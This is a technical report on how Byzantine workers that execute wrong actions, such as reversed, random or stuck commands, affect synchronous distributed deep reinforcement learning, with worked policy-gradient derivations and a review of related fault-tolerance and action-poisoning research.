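# Byzantine workers that take wrong actions in distributed deep reinforcement learning

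## How many workers train one policy

Distributed deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make decisions by trial and error, with many copies of the network gathering experience at the same time. Each copy runs on a worker, which acts in its own instance of the task, such as its own video game or robot arm. In the synchronised form, the workers pool their experience for a single update to the network, and every worker receives the updated network. A worker is Byzantine if it may depart from this procedure in any way, through a fault or sabotage, while still taking part. In the case considered here, the worker executes a different action from the one the network chose, for instance left instead of right. The damage can spread to the other workers because the Byzantine worker's experience goes into the update they all receive.

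Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues (2020) ran experiments of this kind on Atari games in *Ubiquitous Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge*. They trained with 16 workers, each acting for 5 steps between updates. The running example here uses the same numbers.

### Pong as a decision problem

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth. The network being trained controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The state is what the network receives before it acts, by default a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels, according to the simulator's reference page, Farama Foundation's *Pong*. In practice, programs combine several recent pictures, because a single one does not show which way the ball is moving. The action is one of six joystick commands, including RIGHT and LEFT, which move the paddle in opposite directions along its edge of the screen.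 The reward is a number that the game returns after each action: +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the network's own paddle, and 0 otherwise.

Most steps therefore bring no reward at all, and the hit that wins a point may come twenty steps before the point. What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

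$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) uses 0.99 in its Atari experiments, so a point received twenty steps from now counts for about 0.82 and a point received a hundred steps from now for about 0.37.

The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Here it is a neural network with weights θ whose last layer gives the probability $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ of each action a in state s. The program samples an action from these probabilities, because if it always took the most probable action, it would never collect evidence about the other actions.

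### The policy gradient

Training has to find the direction to change the weights θ that increases the expected return, called the policy gradient. Nobody can differentiate the game, which is a black box that takes a joystick command and returns a picture and a reward. But the weights affect the game only through the action probabilities, which a program can differentiate.

Take a single decision in state s, and let Q(s,a) be the expected return after action a. The expected return of the decision is the sum of $\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$ over all actions. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so (holding Q fixed)

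$$\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is an average over actions that the policy itself draws. A program can thus estimate it by playing, recording what happened and averaging. With N recorded steps, and with the advantage A in place of Q for a reason that follows shortly, the estimate is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n|s_n)\, A_n.$$

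The first factor is the direction in weight space that makes the recorded action $a_n$ more probable in state $s_n$, regardless of whether the action was good. The second factor, the advantage, is a single number that measures how good the action was. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

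Suppose only two actions exist, up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3, and the network computes these probabilities by applying a softmax to one score per action. If the recorded action is up, the gradient of its log-probability is +0.3 for the up score and −0.3 for the down score. If the recorded action is down, the gradient is +0.7 for the down score and −0.7 for the up score. For the same advantage, a sample changes these scores more when its recorded action was less probable under the current policy.

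### The critic and the advantage

Raw returns would be a poor second factor because they would credit a pointless move along with a clever one. When a rally is nearly won, for example, the return will be high almost whatever the paddle does next. To correct for this, a second network output, the critic, predicts the expected return V(s) from a state s. Subtracting this prediction gives the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action turned out than predicted.

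Subtracting V(s) makes the estimate much less noisy without changing its average. The subtracted term averages to V(s) times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ over the policy's own actions. That second average equals the gradient of the sum of all action probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1. Both this argument and the derivation of the policy gradient require actions drawn from $\pi_\theta$, and neither holds in general for actions from another source.

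Since nobody knows Q, the program has to estimate the advantage too. The simplest estimate needs one step of play, from state s through reward r to the next state s′:

$$A \approx r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Suppose the critic's estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the paddle moves under the ball. The advantage is 0 + 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2, or about 0.3, so the move earns credit before anyone has scored. Now suppose the estimate is already −0.6 because the ball is out of reach. The ball goes past, and the next rally starts with an estimate of 0. The advantage is −1 + 0 + 0.6 = −0.4. The earlier estimate already reflected most of the loss, so the last move is penalized by less than the full point. Zhao and colleagues write the formula without γ, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

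The estimate's accuracy depends on the critic. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) shows that the one-step estimate gives a biased policy gradient unless V is the true value function. Adding up several real rewards before using the critic's value reduces this dependence but adds noise. Mnih and colleagues do this with segments of up to five steps. In a full segment, the estimate for the first step uses five real rewards and then the critic's value, while the estimate for the last step uses one real reward and then the critic's value.

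The critic learns from the same experience as the policy, and its updates reduce the squared difference between its predicted return and the return that followed. In the networks of Mnih and colleagues, the critic and policy also share every layer except the outputs. Bad experience can therefore affect the policy both directly, through the samples, and indirectly, through a critic that has learned from them.

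### One cycle of synchronous training

Synchronous advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which the actor is the policy, combines these parts for many workers. With 16 workers each taking 5 steps, one cycle runs as follows.

1. Every worker downloads the current weights θ, so all 16 hold the same policy.
2. Each worker plays 5 steps of its own game, drawing each action from that policy, and stores the state, action, reward and next state. The games do not restart; each resumes where it stood.
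3. Each worker uploads its 5 samples. The server waits until the last worker has delivered.
4. The server computes an advantage for each of the 80 samples and averages the 80 products of log-probability gradient and advantage into one gradient g.
5. The server changes the weights to θ + ηg, where the learning rate η sets the length of the step, and updates the critic from the same 80 samples. Then the cycle starts again.

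The batch size of 80 is the number of steps per worker times the number of workers, and the documentation of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used software library, defines A2C's batch size the same way. Each sample carries 1.25% of the weight in the average, and each worker carries 6.25%. Real implementations usually add a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the policy does not settle on one action too early. This bonus depends on the current policy and the states a worker visited, not on the actions the worker recorded.

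Running many games at once makes training faster and steadier. Mnih and colleagues found that, with their actor-critic method, 16 parallel learners reached a fixed score on seven Atari games 12.5 times as fast as one learner, on average. Training is steadier because successive frames of one game look alike, so a single player learns from long runs of similar situations, while 16 players are in 16 different situations at any moment. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still gives this as the reason why parallel workers help. But more workers are not always better. In *Gossip-based Actor-Learner Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Assran, Romoff and colleagues (2019) trained A2C on six Atari games with growing numbers of simulators and counted a run as a success if it beat half the usual 16-simulator score. The number of successes fell markedly in every game as simulators were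 added. A large synchronous run can evidently fail without any faulty workers, which is a reason to require a fault-free comparison run before blaming a faulty worker.

Mnih and colleagues introduced the asynchronous version, A3C, in which each worker computes a gradient from its own few steps and applies it to the shared weights without waiting for the others. By then other workers may have changed those weights, so the gradient can be out of date. The synchronous version, A2C, avoids this problem, but its faster workers must wait for the slowest one. In the notes to its A2C release, OpenAI reported that its synchronous implementation performed better than its asynchronous ones, and that it had seen no evidence that the noise from asynchrony helps.

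A3C applies a faulty worker's gradient to the weights on its own, whereas A2C first averages it with the gradients of 15 other workers. In each A2C cycle all 16 gradients are available at once, so a server could compare them by using an aggregation rule other than the plain average.

### Uploading experience or uploading gradients

In the cycle above, the workers send experience and the server computes the gradient. Each worker could instead compute a gradient from its own 5 samples and send that, leaving the server to average the 16 gradients. If every worker follows the procedure, the update is the same either way. Assran and colleagues note that averaging gradients across several A2C learners is mathematically equivalent to running one learner with all the simulators.

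In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021), workers send gradients rather than the raw record because the record may be private. The paper's example is a group of hospitals that want a common treatment policy but cannot share patient data.

The two designs are not interchangeable when workers may be faulty, because a faulty worker has less freedom if it uploads experience than if it uploads gradients. A worker that uploads a gradient can send any vector, and Fan and colleagues assume that their Byzantine workers can do this. A worker that uploads experience can misreport states, actions and rewards, but the server computes the log-probability gradient itself from its own copy of the weights. The server can also examine the reported states and actions, which it can't do if it receives only a gradient. Zhao and colleagues pool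 experience in their Atari experiments.

### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

Papers on this subject often call the workers agents and the arrangement multi-agent reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues distinguish two different situations that this term covers. In the first, several learners work on the same individual task to learn it faster, from more varied experience or with some redundancy. In the second, the agents learn to interact with each other, as when robots have to hold a formation or avoid colliding.

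When workers train one policy in separate copies of a task, one worker's mistakes can reach the others only through the shared weights. If sixteen workers play separate games of Pong with learning switched off, a worker that moves its paddle the wrong way loses its own points and does not affect the other fifteen games. Teammates in one environment can affect each other through the environment itself. A robot that turns left when its policy chose right may drive into its neighbour, even if the policy is no longer being trained. This report covers the arrangement with separate copies. Fan and colleagues assume it in their problem statement, where every worker operates in its own copy of the task and no two workers communicate.

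### The Byzantine fault

The word "Byzantine" comes from research on reliable computers. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) studied faulty processors that send inconsistent information to the others, but did not use the word. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced it by describing divisions of an army camped around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, but some of them are traitors. In a note on the paper, Lamport recalled that the main reason for writing it was to give the problem its new name.

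In the Byzantine generals problem, loyal generals follow the agreed algorithm, while the traitors "may do anything they wish", including sending messages that look like everyone else's. Lamport and colleagues contrast this with the common, more optimistic assumption that a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly. In A2C, a worker that goes silent is easy to notice because the server has to wait for its 5 samples. A worker that delivers 5 well-formed samples on time causes no such delay, even if the paddle went the wrong way in the play that produced them.

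The definition also does not depend on why a component misbehaves. Lamport and colleagues distinguish random malfunction from malicious intelligence only when they discuss how hard a message signature must be to forge. A crossed cable in a robot and an attacker with access to its motors can produce the same wrong movements, and the server then receives the same record.

The best-known result of the 1982 theory is that generals who exchange unsigned messages can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal, because a traitor can tell different generals different things. This limit does not carry over to workers that report only to one trusted server, so Fan and colleagues aim to tolerate any number of Byzantine workers below half.

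The second requirement in the story, that a few traitors must not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, does carry over. Lamport and colleagues meet it by combining the generals' reports with a robust method such as a majority vote. They add that voting among processors relies on all non-faulty processors producing the same output, which they do if they receive the same input. Sixteen workers in sixteen different rallies have different inputs, so their gradients differ even when nothing is wrong, and a server cannot treat disagreement as proof of a fault. In the model of Fan and colleagues, a Byzantine worker also need not misbehave in every round, so the server cannot rely on the same worker being at fault each time.

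## What counts as a wrong action

At each step, a worker samples an action a from its copy of the shared policy, $\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)$, and sends it to its game or motors. The action is wrong if a fault or an attack causes the environment to receive a different action a′. In Pong, for example, the policy might sample RIGHT while the game receives LEFT. The game then carries out LEFT, and the picture and reward it returns are the genuine results of that move.

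*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a general model of actions that change before they reach the environment. Standard theory assumes that the environment receives exactly the actions that the policy draws. The model adds a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a|\pi,s)$, the probability that action a reaches the environment in state s when the policy is π. The paper calls π the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. The two are equal if nothing modifies the actions. Since the function can take any form, the model covers defective actuators, damaged robots, networks that lost precision when engineers compressed them to fit small hardware, and human supervisors who override dangerous choices.

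A worker's empirical policy can look healthy even when its actions are wrong, so the definition has to compare a with a′ at each step. Suppose an untrained policy gives RIGHT and LEFT a probability of 0.5 each, and a fault swaps the two every time. The game still receives each command half the time, as it would from a healthy worker, but every command differs from the one the policy chose.

### Reversed actions

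A reversed worker sends the environment a′ = σ(a) instead of the action a that its policy selected, where σ is a fixed swap of actions with σ(σ(a)) = a. The worker therefore executes a′ with the probability that the policy selects σ(a′), which is $\pi_\theta(\sigma(a')|s)$. For example, if σ swaps up and down, and the policy selects up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3, the reversed worker goes down with probability 0.7.

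Zhao and colleagues set their Byzantine workers to perform "opposite" actions. In their one example, from Pong, the worker executes action 3 when the policy outputs action 2. In the simulator, action 2 is RIGHT and action 3 is LEFT. The paper does not list the other pairs.

Two actions can be swapped in only one way, but with more actions, which ones count as opposites is partly the experimenter's choice. Four actions, the number in the Atari game Breakout, can be split into pairs in three ways, and six actions in fifteen. In Breakout, RIGHT and LEFT are natural opposites, but "do nothing" and "fire" are not. An experimenter may swap "do nothing" with "fire" or leave both unchanged, and these choices produce different faults even though both are described as taking the "opposite" action.

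If the swap leaves some action unchanged, the share of wrong actions can be lower than the share of steps at which the swap is on. Zhao and colleagues put the number of actions in Pong at five, whereas the simulator's reference page lists six. Five actions cannot be divided into pairs, so at least one would have to map to itself. Whenever the policy chose that action, even a worker whose swap is always on would execute it correctly.

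Permanent reversal keeps the swap on at every step. Intermittent reversal switches it on and off, like a loose connection. Zhao and colleagues vary the intermittent kind by the number of affected workers, the number of wrong steps between two updates, and the fraction of updates in which any wrong steps occur. If a worker instead reverses each action independently with probability p, its empirical policy is

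$$(1-p)\,\pi_\theta(a|s) + p\,\pi_\theta(\sigma(a)|s).$$

For the policy with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the probability of going up falls from 0.7 to 0.66 when p = 0.1 and to 0.5 when p = 0.5. At p = 0.5, the executed action no longer depends on the policy's choice. Full reversal does a different kind of damage, because the policy's choice still completely determines the executed action.

### Random, stuck and shifted actions

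A worker can also act at random. Fan and colleagues simulate hardware failure this way in one experiment, where the Byzantine workers ignore the server's policy. A worker that picks uniformly among six actions matches the policy's choice one time in six on average, so about 83% of its actions are wrong.

A jammed joystick would send the same command, say LEFT, at every step. The probability of a wrong action is then one minus the probability that the policy chooses LEFT. This probability isn't constant, because training changes the policy. If the policy becomes more likely to choose LEFT in some situation, the worker takes fewer wrong actions there, even though the joystick is still jammed.

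Robots and vehicles usually take continuous commands, such as an angle or a torque, and here the typical fault is a shift. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) uses the example of a car whose policy chooses the steering angle α while the wheels turn by α + ε. With a constant ε, the car pulls to one side even when the policy steers straight ahead. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) uses an error proportional to the command:

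$$a' = a + \delta \odot a,$$

where ⊙ multiplies component by component, so that each component of the command has its own percentage error. A δ of 0.2 turns a command of 0.5 into 0.6 and leaves a command of 0 unchanged. The paper compares random values of δ with damaging values that an evolutionary search finds. A δ of −2 in every component would reverse each command exactly.

The share of wrong actions is a useful measure mainly for discrete actions, as in the Atari games. With continuous commands, real motors nearly always miss the requested value by a little, so almost every action would count as wrong. The size of the error then matters more than its frequency.

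### Cases at the edge of the definition

Exploration is the easiest case to confuse with a fault. A policy that gives LEFT a probability of 3% will sometimes sample LEFT, perhaps when it is a very bad move. If the game then receives LEFT, the action is not wrong in the sense used here, even if it turns out badly. Policy gradient training needs such samples to make LEFT less likely in that situation.

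Some algorithms explore by adding noise to the action after the policy has chosen it. This noise is neither a fault nor an attack, because every worker adds it by design and the learning algorithm allows for it, although it is mathematically a modification of the action and Langlois and Everitt count it as one. A supervisor who stops a car from driving off the road also falls outside the definition, even though the executed action differs from the chosen one. Both cases can be mathematically identical to a fault, so whether a changed action counts as a "fault or attack" depends on what the designers intended and cannot be determined from the data alone.

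A worker that missed a download and still runs outdated weights is not taking a wrong action, because the environment receives the action that the worker's copy of the network chose. The worker still violates the synchronous procedure, since its samples come from a different policy than the server assumes. The effect may be negligible if the copy is one update old and large if it is thousands of updates old.

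A crashed worker takes no wrong actions because it sends nothing and executes nothing. Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues (2024) still classify workers as Byzantine if they omit updates or send them in the wrong format, in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*. If only the motor fails and the computer keeps running, the worker delivers its samples on time, but every sample comes from a robot that stood still. This counts as a wrong action, specifically a stuck action in which the fixed command is "do nothing".

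Finally, a wrong action can be harmless. In Pong, the command RIGHTFIRE moves the paddle the same way as RIGHT and also presses the button. If the button has no effect during a rally, a worker that swaps these two commands could have a very high share of wrong actions and still play as well as before. Even swapping RIGHT and LEFT does little harm while the ball is at the far end of the screen and the paddle has time to return. The definition covers which action the environment received, not the damage, which depends on how much the two actions differ in value in that state.

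### How wrong actions differ from other faults

Several other faults can spoil a worker's contribution. Zhao and colleagues cite a review that sorts attacks on deep reinforcement learning by target (rewards, policies, observations or the environment), and they present wrong actions as an addition to that list. The table shows what happens in each case when a healthy worker would have chosen RIGHT.

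| Fault | What the game receives | What reaches the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | LEFT | The real picture and reward that follow LEFT |
| False reward | RIGHT | The real picture with an altered reward |
| False observation | Whatever the policy chooses on seeing the altered picture | An altered picture with the real reward |
| Corrupted gradient | RIGHT | A vector that need not match the play |

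Wrong actions and false observations are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Suppose a worker playing Pong has its camera mounted upside down. A high ball appears low in its images, so its policy sends the paddle the wrong way. The worker executes the action its policy chose, so the fault lies in the observation. But Pong is nearly symmetrical from top to bottom, and in the inverted images the command RIGHT moves the paddle in the direction that LEFT should. A worker that swaps the two commands would report the same effect. Apart from details such as the score display, the two workers could deliver the same data.

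A faulty worker has much more freedom when it can corrupt its gradient. Fan and colleagues test three kinds of corrupted gradient: a random vector, the correct gradient multiplied by −2.5, and a vector that the Byzantine workers craft together to do damage while passing the server's check for faulty gradients. In their experiments, 3 of the 10 workers are Byzantine. If all ten workers computed the same gradient g and those three multiplied it by −2.5, the plain average would be (7g − 7.5g)/10, or −0.05g, barely reversing the update. A single Byzantine worker among 16 could also reverse the update by multiplying its gradient by any factor below −15.

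A worker whose only fault is wrong actions cannot choose such a factor. The shared policy determines the direction in which each of its 5 samples pushes the weights, and the size of the push depends on the game's rewards and the critic's predictions. The worker can contribute a large gradient only by reaching a situation where the game and the critic produce one. A general Byzantine worker has no such limits. In the model of Jordan and colleagues, a single entity may control all the Byzantine workers, know every message and every worker's internal state, and send any values.

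*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) makes a similar distinction between data poisoning, in which malicious workers corrupt their training trajectories, and model poisoning, in which they send crafted updates. It gives random action as an example of data poisoning. Data poisoning is broader than wrong actions, because it would also include a worker that acts correctly and then edits its log. The paper excludes attackers who manipulate the environment or the rewards, which it considers often impractical. A worker can take wrong actions without such access, for example because of a broken motor.

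### Which action the record holds

When a worker takes a wrong action, the reward r and next state s′ in its sample result from the executed action a′. The sample may contain either the chosen action a, giving (s, a, r, s′), or a′, giving (s, a′, r, s′).

Whether the record holds the chosen action or the executed one depends on at what point the program writes its log. If a technician has swapped the wires to a robot's motor, the controller computes a right turn, logs "right" and applies the voltage, but the robot turns left. The fault occurs after the log entry, so the record holds the chosen action. In another case, a vehicle has a safety controller that can override the policy and logs the final action. Its distance sensor is broken, so it brakes for obstacles that do not exist. If the policy chooses to accelerate and the safety controller brakes instead, the record correctly contains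 "brake", the executed action.

In a simulation, the same difference can come from the position of one line of code. The record holds the chosen action if the program stores the policy's output before swapping the action sent to the game, and the executed action if it stores the action after the swap. A person watching the two games would see no difference in how the worker plays.

The derivation of the policy gradient assumes that actions are drawn from the policy $\pi_\theta$ and that each action is paired with its own result. A chosen-action record violates the second assumption because it pairs the policy's actions with the results of other actions. An executed-action record has the correct results, but its actions were not drawn from $\pi_\theta$.

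### What earlier work assumed about the record

Research on action-robust reinforcement learning mostly assumes that the learner knows which action was executed. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) wanted policies that still perform well when something disturbs their actions. In one version of their problem, an adversary's action replaces the policy's action with probability α. They compare this to a sudden push. In another, the environment receives (1 − α)a + αā, a blend of the policy's action a and the adversary's action ā. They compare this to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

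In the work of Tessler and colleagues, the adversary is part of the training program. A second neural network learns to pick damaging actions. The program adds some exploration noise to the resulting action, executes it, and stores the action as executed. The critic also accounts for the adversary when it estimates future returns. In most of the simulated robot tasks, training this way gave better results than the standard algorithm, even in tests without disturbances. One exception was pole balancing, where the version with random replacement did worse. Tessler and colleagues suggest that too strong an adversary can keep the learner from solving that task at all.

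They also tried collecting data without the adversary's interference, keeping the rest of the method the same. For random replacement, the improvement then disappeared, so the disturbed actions themselves had contributed to it. Executing actions that the policy did not choose is evidently not harmful in itself. It helped a single learner that recorded the disturbed actions and used an algorithm designed for them. That setting is very different from one with 16 workers and a server that does not know one of them is faulty.

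Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, developed the version with random replacement further. Their physical causes include actuator noise, limited motor power and, in medicine, patients who refuse, forget or overdose on their medication. The value of a state under the best robust policy is

$$V(s) = (1-\rho)\max_a Q(s,a) + \rho\min_b Q(s,b),$$

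where ρ is the probability of losing control. If the best action is worth 1, the worst is worth −1 and ρ is 0.1, the state is worth 0.8. The formula assumes the worst available action, whereas a fixed swap gives the worst action in some states and a tolerable one in others. The algorithm trains in an undisturbed simulator and picks the adversarial actions itself, so it again knows what it executed.

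*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) considers an attacker that can replace any of the learner's actions before it reaches the environment, for example by manipulating a car's brake signal. The learner does not know this, so it records the action it chose and treats the reward and next state as results of that action. The attacker tries to make the learner adopt a particular target policy while changing as few actions as possible.

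In Liu and Lai's simplest attack, the attacker swaps the best action in each state with the target action whenever the learner picks either one. The target action then looks best in the learner's records, so the learner comes to prefer it. But the attacker then has to change nearly every choice back into the best action, so the learner's expected reward does not suffer. Liu and Lai consider both the effort and the lack of damage drawbacks.

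A better attack leaves the target action alone and replaces other choices with the worst available action, so that everything except the target looks bad to the learner. As the learner adopts the target policy, fewer of its choices need replacing, and the proportion of changed actions falls towards zero over a long run. Liu and Lai prove this for learners that would otherwise approach the best policy in problems with finitely many states and actions. They also give a version for an attacker who starts without knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. Unlike a crossed wire, an attacker can choose when to change actions, so a small share of well-timed wrong actions can be enough.

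The proof also shows a limit on the attacker's power, because it requires the target policy to do better than the worst available action in every state. Wrong actions can only produce real results, so in a state where this condition failed, the attacker would have no action whose results look worse than the target's. An attacker who could falsify rewards would not need this condition.

Which action the learner records affects whether Q-learning can withstand modified actions. Q-learning estimates the return of each action in each state and prefers the action with the highest estimate. Langlois and Everitt show that it eventually finds the policy that would be best without any interference, however the actions are modified, because the learner credits each result to the executed action and its estimates remain correct. In Liu and Lai's analysis, the learner credits the result to the chosen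 action instead and learns false values. They show that their attack makes a version of Q-learning follow the attacker's target policy almost all the time.

Studies with many workers are less explicit about which action is recorded. Fan and colleagues explain that random actions lead to false gradients because the trajectories no longer follow the policy, which is consistent with recording the executed actions. Zhao and colleagues do not state which action their workers stored. They write that the Byzantine workers perform wrong actions "unknowingly", which suggests that the workers stored the chosen action, since a worker unaware of the swap would log the action its policy chose. But the word may only mean that the workers are faulty rather than malicious, so the Atari results could have come from storing either action.

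## How wrong actions change the averaged gradient

The direction that training should follow has an exact formula, the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved:

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

J is the expected return, $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state s, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the worker executes a in state s and then follows the policy. A worker that takes wrong actions visits different states and gets different returns, and it may also report actions at the wrong frequencies. Which of these errors matter depends on whether the worker records the action it chose or the one it executed. The formulas and worked numbers below without a named source are new derivations from the theorem,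 not published results.

### When the record holds the chosen action

Take a worker with a permanent swap σ. Its policy chooses a, its program logs a, and the game executes σ(a). Now imagine a second version of the game with a rewired joystick, in which pressing a does what σ(a) does in the original. A healthy worker playing the rewired game would produce the same records with the same probabilities. The theorem holds there too, so the reversed worker computes a perfectly correct gradient, but of $J_\sigma$, the expected return in the rewired game. If a fraction f of the workers are reversed, the plain average is, in expectation,

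$$(1-f)\nabla J + f\,\nabla J_\sigma = \nabla\big[(1-f)J + f J_\sigma\big].$$

If one of 16 workers reverses its actions, the server trains a single policy to do well on average over 15 normal games and one game in which the actions are reversed.

The equivalence behind this formula appears in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020), which shows that changing an action on its way to the environment has the same effect on the learner as changing the action's label in the stored record. Langlois and Everitt note that if the learner observes the action before its modification, the modification becomes part of the environment's dynamics. In one of their test tasks, the learner moves on a small grid and can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random moves often replace its own. Q-learning that learns from the executed actions drinks the whisky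 because it does not account for the replacements. They write that it would learn to avoid the whisky if its record held the chosen actions instead. The modification can be treated as part of the dynamics only if the replacement depends solely on the state and the policy's choice there. A fixed swap meets this condition.

Intermittent reversal leads to a different objective. Suppose every worker reverses each action independently with probability u. Each worker's transition probabilities are then a weighted average of the normal ones, with weight 1−u, and those with reversed actions, with weight u. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (2022) calls such an averaged task an "imaginary environment", since it need not match any worker's actual task. *Single-Loop Federated Actor-Critic across Heterogeneous Environments* (2024) contrasts it with a mixture, where one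 task is drawn at random and kept for the whole run of play. Permanent reversal of some workers gives a mixture.

Once a game has two moves, the effect of wrong actions can depend on how they are distributed among workers, even when their overall share is the same. Suppose the reward is 1 if both moves are right and 0 otherwise, and the policy always chooses the right move. If one of 16 workers always reverses its moves, the average return is 15/16, or about 0.94. If all 16 workers reverse one move in 16 at random, the average return is (15/16)², or about 0.88. The share of wrong actions is 1/16 in both cases.

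### A game with one step and two actions

The smallest case that shows how much a reversed worker hurts has one step and two actions, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. Let p be the probability that the policy chooses the good action, and let the critic predict p, the correct value for a healthy worker. We calculate only the gradient component for the good action's logit, its score before the softmax. For this component, the log-probability gradient is 1−p if the recorded action is good and −p if it is bad.

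A healthy worker records "good" with probability p and has an advantage of 1−p. It records "bad" with probability 1−p and has an advantage of −p. Its expected contribution is

$$p\,(1-p)(1-p) + (1-p)(-p)(-p) = p(1-p).$$

A reversed worker that records the chosen action gets a reward of 0 when it records "good" and 1 when it records "bad". The products, (1−p)(0−p) and (−p)(1−p), both equal −p(1−p), so every sample pushes the policy the wrong way by the same amount.

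If the record holds the executed action, the reversed worker records "good" with probability 1−p and "bad" with probability p, and each record has its proper reward. The contribution becomes

$$(1-p)(1-p)^2 + p\cdot p^2 = (1-p)^3 + p^3.$$

This is always positive. It equals the healthy contribution at p = 1/2 and exceeds it everywhere else. The same method covers the other kinds of wrong action:

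| Worker | Chosen action recorded | Executed action recorded | Values at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | p(1−p) | p(1−p) | 0.09 and 0.09 |
| Permanently reversed | −p(1−p) | (1−p)³ + p³ | −0.09 and 0.73 |
| Random, both actions equally likely | 0 | ½(1−p)² + ½p² | 0 and 0.41 |
| Stuck on the bad action | 0 | p² | 0 and 0.81 |

When the recorded action is the one the policy chose, not the one the worker took, random and stuck workers contribute nothing to the gradient on average, because their rewards do not depend on the policy's choice. They only shrink the averaged gradient. Workers that reverse actions do more harm because their rewards still depend fully on the policy's choice, but with the wrong sign.

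If one of 16 workers is permanently reversed and the chosen actions are recorded, the averaged gradient is (15 − 1)/16, or 87.5%, of the healthy gradient. If a fraction f of the workers is reversed, the multiplier is 1 − 2f, which reaches zero at f = 1/2 and is negative beyond that. In the 16-worker example, if the server followed exact gradients at a fixed learning rate, the policy would take the same path as without the fault but need 8/7 as many updates, about 14% more.

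*Rate or Fate?* (2026) found the same kind of threshold for a different fault, a checker that sometimes errs when it marks results as right or wrong during training. Learning is proportional to the rate at which the checker passes right answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones (TPR − FPR). The policy improves if this difference is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. A checker that inverts its verdict with probability f has a difference of (1−f) − f, which is again 1−2f.

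### When the record holds the executed action

In the example, the reversed worker helps training instead of hindering it when the executed action is recorded. At p = 0.9, this worker executes the bad action nine times in ten and receives no reward each time. The policy assigns that action a low probability, so each of these samples changes the logits a lot. The average gradient over 16 workers rises from 0.09 to 0.13.

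This result depends on the critic's prediction, though. For a healthy worker, an error in that prediction does not change the average gradient, because the log-probability gradient averages to zero over the policy's own actions. For the reversed worker at p = 0.9, the log-probability gradient averages to 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.8, so the critic's error does change the average gradient. If the critic predicts −0.1 instead of 0.9, the healthy worker's average contribution is still 0.09, but the reversed worker's falls from 0.73 to −0.07, even though the recorded action and its reward are correct in both cases.

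Random actions have also been harmful in experiments, although according to the table a random worker should help when its executed actions are recorded. When Fan and colleagues made 3 of 10 workers act at random while training a simulated running robot, two methods with no defence against faulty workers failed to learn at all. The share of faulty workers was larger than the example's one in 16, and a robot's commands are continuous, so a random command can be far from anything the policy would choose. With the usual bell-shaped policy, the log-probability gradient grows with that distance, so a single sample's gradient can be very large.

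The textbook remedy is an importance weight, which multiplies each sample by how much more often the policy would have chosen the action than the worker executed it. If b(a|s) is the probability that the worker executes a, the weight is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{b(a|s)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(\sigma(a)|s)},$$

where the second form holds for a reversed worker. In the example the weights are p/(1−p) for the good action and (1−p)/p for the bad one. Multiplying them in gives p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which is p(1−p), exactly the healthy contribution.

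The weight can become dangerously large when its denominator is small. Suppose a policy for Pong does nothing with probability 0.899, moves right with probability 0.1 and moves left with probability 0.001. A reversed worker moves right only once in 1,000 steps on average, or once in 200 updates at 5 steps each. That sample gets a weight of 100, so it outweighs the other 79 samples in the batch combined. Intermittent faults are much easier to correct. If the worker reverses each action with probability u, the weight can never exceed 1/(1−u), which is 2 for a worker that reverses half its actions. No weight can correct for a stuck joystick, because the worker never executes the other actions.

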